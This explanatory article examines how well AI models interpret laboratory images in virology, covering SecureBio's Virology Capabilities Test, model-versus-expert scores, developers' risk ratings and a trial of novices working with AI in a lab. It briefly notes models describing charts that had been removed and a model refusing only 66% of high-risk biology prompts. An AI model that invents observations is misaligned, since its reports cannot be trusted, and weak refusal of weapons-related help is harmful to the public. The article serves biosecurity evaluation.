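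Images matter because laboratory work often goes wrong in visible ways. A researcher whose cells look odd might show a picture to an experienced colleague, who recognises the problem. Textbooks contain little of this knowledge, which people mostly pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations. Someone planning to misuse biology may have no such colleagues, but a model that can interpret such pictures could partly replace them.

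### How SecureBio built its test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, created the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure this skill. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of almost six years of research experience wrote more than 500 questions based on their own experiments. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and SecureBio dropped those they could answer.

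That left 322 questions: 221 with an image and 101 with text only. The questions cover standard methods that laboratories use every day for beneficial work. SecureBio excluded a small amount of material that it considered too hazardous.

SecureBio then gave expert virologists questions in their stated specialities, and the experts averaged 22.1%. o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, and it outscored 94% of the experts on the questions each expert had answered.

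The experts' low average is partly due to strict scoring. In the version that OpenAI describes, each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false one. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of getting a question with *k* statements right is

*q*^*k*

With six statements per question, the experts' score of 22.1% corresponds to judging each statement correctly about 78% of the time, and o3's 43.8% to about 87%. o3 could therefore answer about twice as many questions correctly while being only moderately better at judging each statement.

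The answer key is also only the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying this consensus, and that models are good at it because they have learned from the writing of the whole field. It also found that models consistently disagreed with the key on some questions. If the key is wrong, an expert who gives the right answer is marked wrong. The web-search check wouldn't remove such a question, because the non-experts would probably be marked wrong too.

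A model can outscore the median expert without being a reasoning model. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, did so before OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models that autumn.

### Scores since o3

SecureBio has continued to run the test on new models, often before their release and with the developer's biological filters off. The table shows the results.

| | Score | Share of experts beaten |
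|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own fields | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.8% | not given |

SecureBio reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to beat every expert and that GPT-5.5 was the second. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks such scores, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 48% in *Biological weapons development*.

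SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, but that margin comes from running the same questions at least ten times. Treating the 322 questions as a sample of all the questions virologists might ask gives a 95% margin of about 5.5 points. The gaps between the scores of the last three OpenAI models are smaller than that, although comparing models on identical questions removes some of the uncertainty.

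Scores also depend on how testers treat refusals. SecureBio's score for Astra leaves out the questions it refused. OpenAI reports 55.78% from its own run, or 63.11% if every refusal counts as correct. The difference implies that Astra refused about 24 questions, and leaving those out would give a score of about 60%. OpenAI uses the highest figure as a cautious estimate of what the model knows. Working virologists probably get less help with ordinary laboratory methods because of these refusals.

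### How much the image matters

None of these scores shows how much the models relied on the images. A detailed description of an experiment may reveal the answer, so a model might do equally well without the photo.

Astra's score of 55.78% corresponds to about 180 correct answers. Even if it got all 101 text-only questions right, it must also have answered 79 of the 221 image questions correctly, or at least about 36%. That is more than the experts averaged on their own questions, but Astra may have answered some of the image questions from the text alone.

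SecureBio also plots results for the text-only questions separately. The gap between those and the full test can't isolate the effect of the images, because the two sets contain different questions and one may be harder. A better test would put the 221 image questions to the same model twice, once with the picture and once without. A fall in score from 50% to 45% would mean the model was getting most of its answers from the text, while a fall to 10% would mean it depended on the pictures. The tester would also need to check for invented observations, since OpenAI's models often answered questions about charts that the company had removed.

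SecureBio's experts showed GPT-5.5 two figures from an unpublished study, which were very unlikely to be in its training data, and it interpreted both correctly. Two figures are too few to estimate how often it would interpret such figures correctly.

### What the developers decided

OpenAI gives a "High" rating to models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. It didn't give o3 that rating in April 2025. For that decision, it used 350 questions from SecureBio in an easier format with only one correct answer each. Every model it tested, including the older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%, so beating that average did little to show whether o3 had reached a new level of risk. OpenAI did warn that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices in this way. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent became OpenAI's first product with a High rating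 three months later.

As a precaution, OpenAI also treats GPT-6 Astra as High. It looked at four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, including the VCT, and set a threshold for each based on human experts' scores. Astra passed three of the thresholds, though one only if its refusals count as correct. OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three tests because models may have reached the top of their useful range. The third is the VCT, so it is probably the most informative of the three.

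The VCT threshold is 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. But o3 had scored 43.8% in SecureBio's test and didn't get a High rating, so passing the threshold is evidently not enough to decide the rating. OpenAI says further studies in real laboratories could change its conclusion about Astra.

Anthropic included a multimodal virology test in its assessment of Claude Opus 4. It released the model with ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would provide enough help to require them. A later Anthropic system card also lists multimodal virology among its biological tests. In its July 2026 card, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as capable of helping with known chemical or biological weapons but not with novel ones, and applies the same ASL-3 protections as for Opus 4.8. Each company bases its decisions on several kinds of evidence, so it is unclear how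 much the image questions contributed.

A model's knowledge matters less if its safeguards work. SecureBio sent GPT-5.6 Sol both harmless and high-risk biology prompts after its limited release. The model answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether such models help beginners in practice comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025 they randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One could use the internet without AI, and the other could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety classifiers off.

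The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together model a virology workflow. They got goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made people anywhere from about a quarter as likely to succeed to more than twice as likely.

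Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. The tasks turned out to be much harder, so the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about 36% of the time. The result is still strong evidence against the planned 40%, because the true rate for novices with AI was probably between 2% and 13% (by the Wilson method).

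Other results favoured AI. In a task that involved keeping cells healthy, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. After seeing the results, the team combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, though the trial doesn't establish it.

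About 60% of the AI group uploaded images to the models. People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at the cell task. The models' comments on the images may still have been useful, because people who were struggling may have uploaded more.

### Why a test score and a laboratory result can differ

In the VCT, an expert has already noticed that something went wrong, chosen a useful image, described the experiment in the correct terms and listed possible explanations. A beginner may photograph the wrong thing, leave out the detail that matters or fail to notice the problem. Beginners are also less able to recognise a bad answer. In one of the trial's tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and the AI group requested the right ones about as often as the internet group.

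SecureBio replies that tutorials and AI models can help a beginner reach the point where they need expert advice, and that its questions cover the problems people are most likely to get stuck on after that. The trial partly supports this, since the AI group got further in most tasks, but few people in either group got to the end.

Laboratory work also takes manual skill. If a beginner has a 50% chance of knowing what to do and an independent 20% chance of doing it well enough, the chance of success is 10%. A model that raised the first figure to 75% would raise the chance of success only to 15%, and the trial would probably have missed that effect despite the large improvement in knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a movement by watching someone do it.

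Participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the trial, but some of the AI group hardly used it afterwards, and 40% never uploaded an image. Those who used the models more didn't do better at the cell task, so more use alone might not have helped. People who were better at asking questions and checking answers might have gained more.

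The trial could understate the risk from current models. GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial, and Astra scores well above o3 on the VCT. The participants also had only eight weeks and couldn't study outside the sessions. But the trial could also overstate the risk, because Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which someone working in secret would have to obtain. They also simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks, so even the few who succeeded hadn't shown they could carry out a complete project.

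The trial wasn't designed to measure the value of image input, because everyone in the AI group could use both text and images. A future trial could give two groups the same model and let only one group upload images. It would need easier tasks or many more participants, since nine successes among 153 participants were too few even to compare people who had AI with people who didn't.
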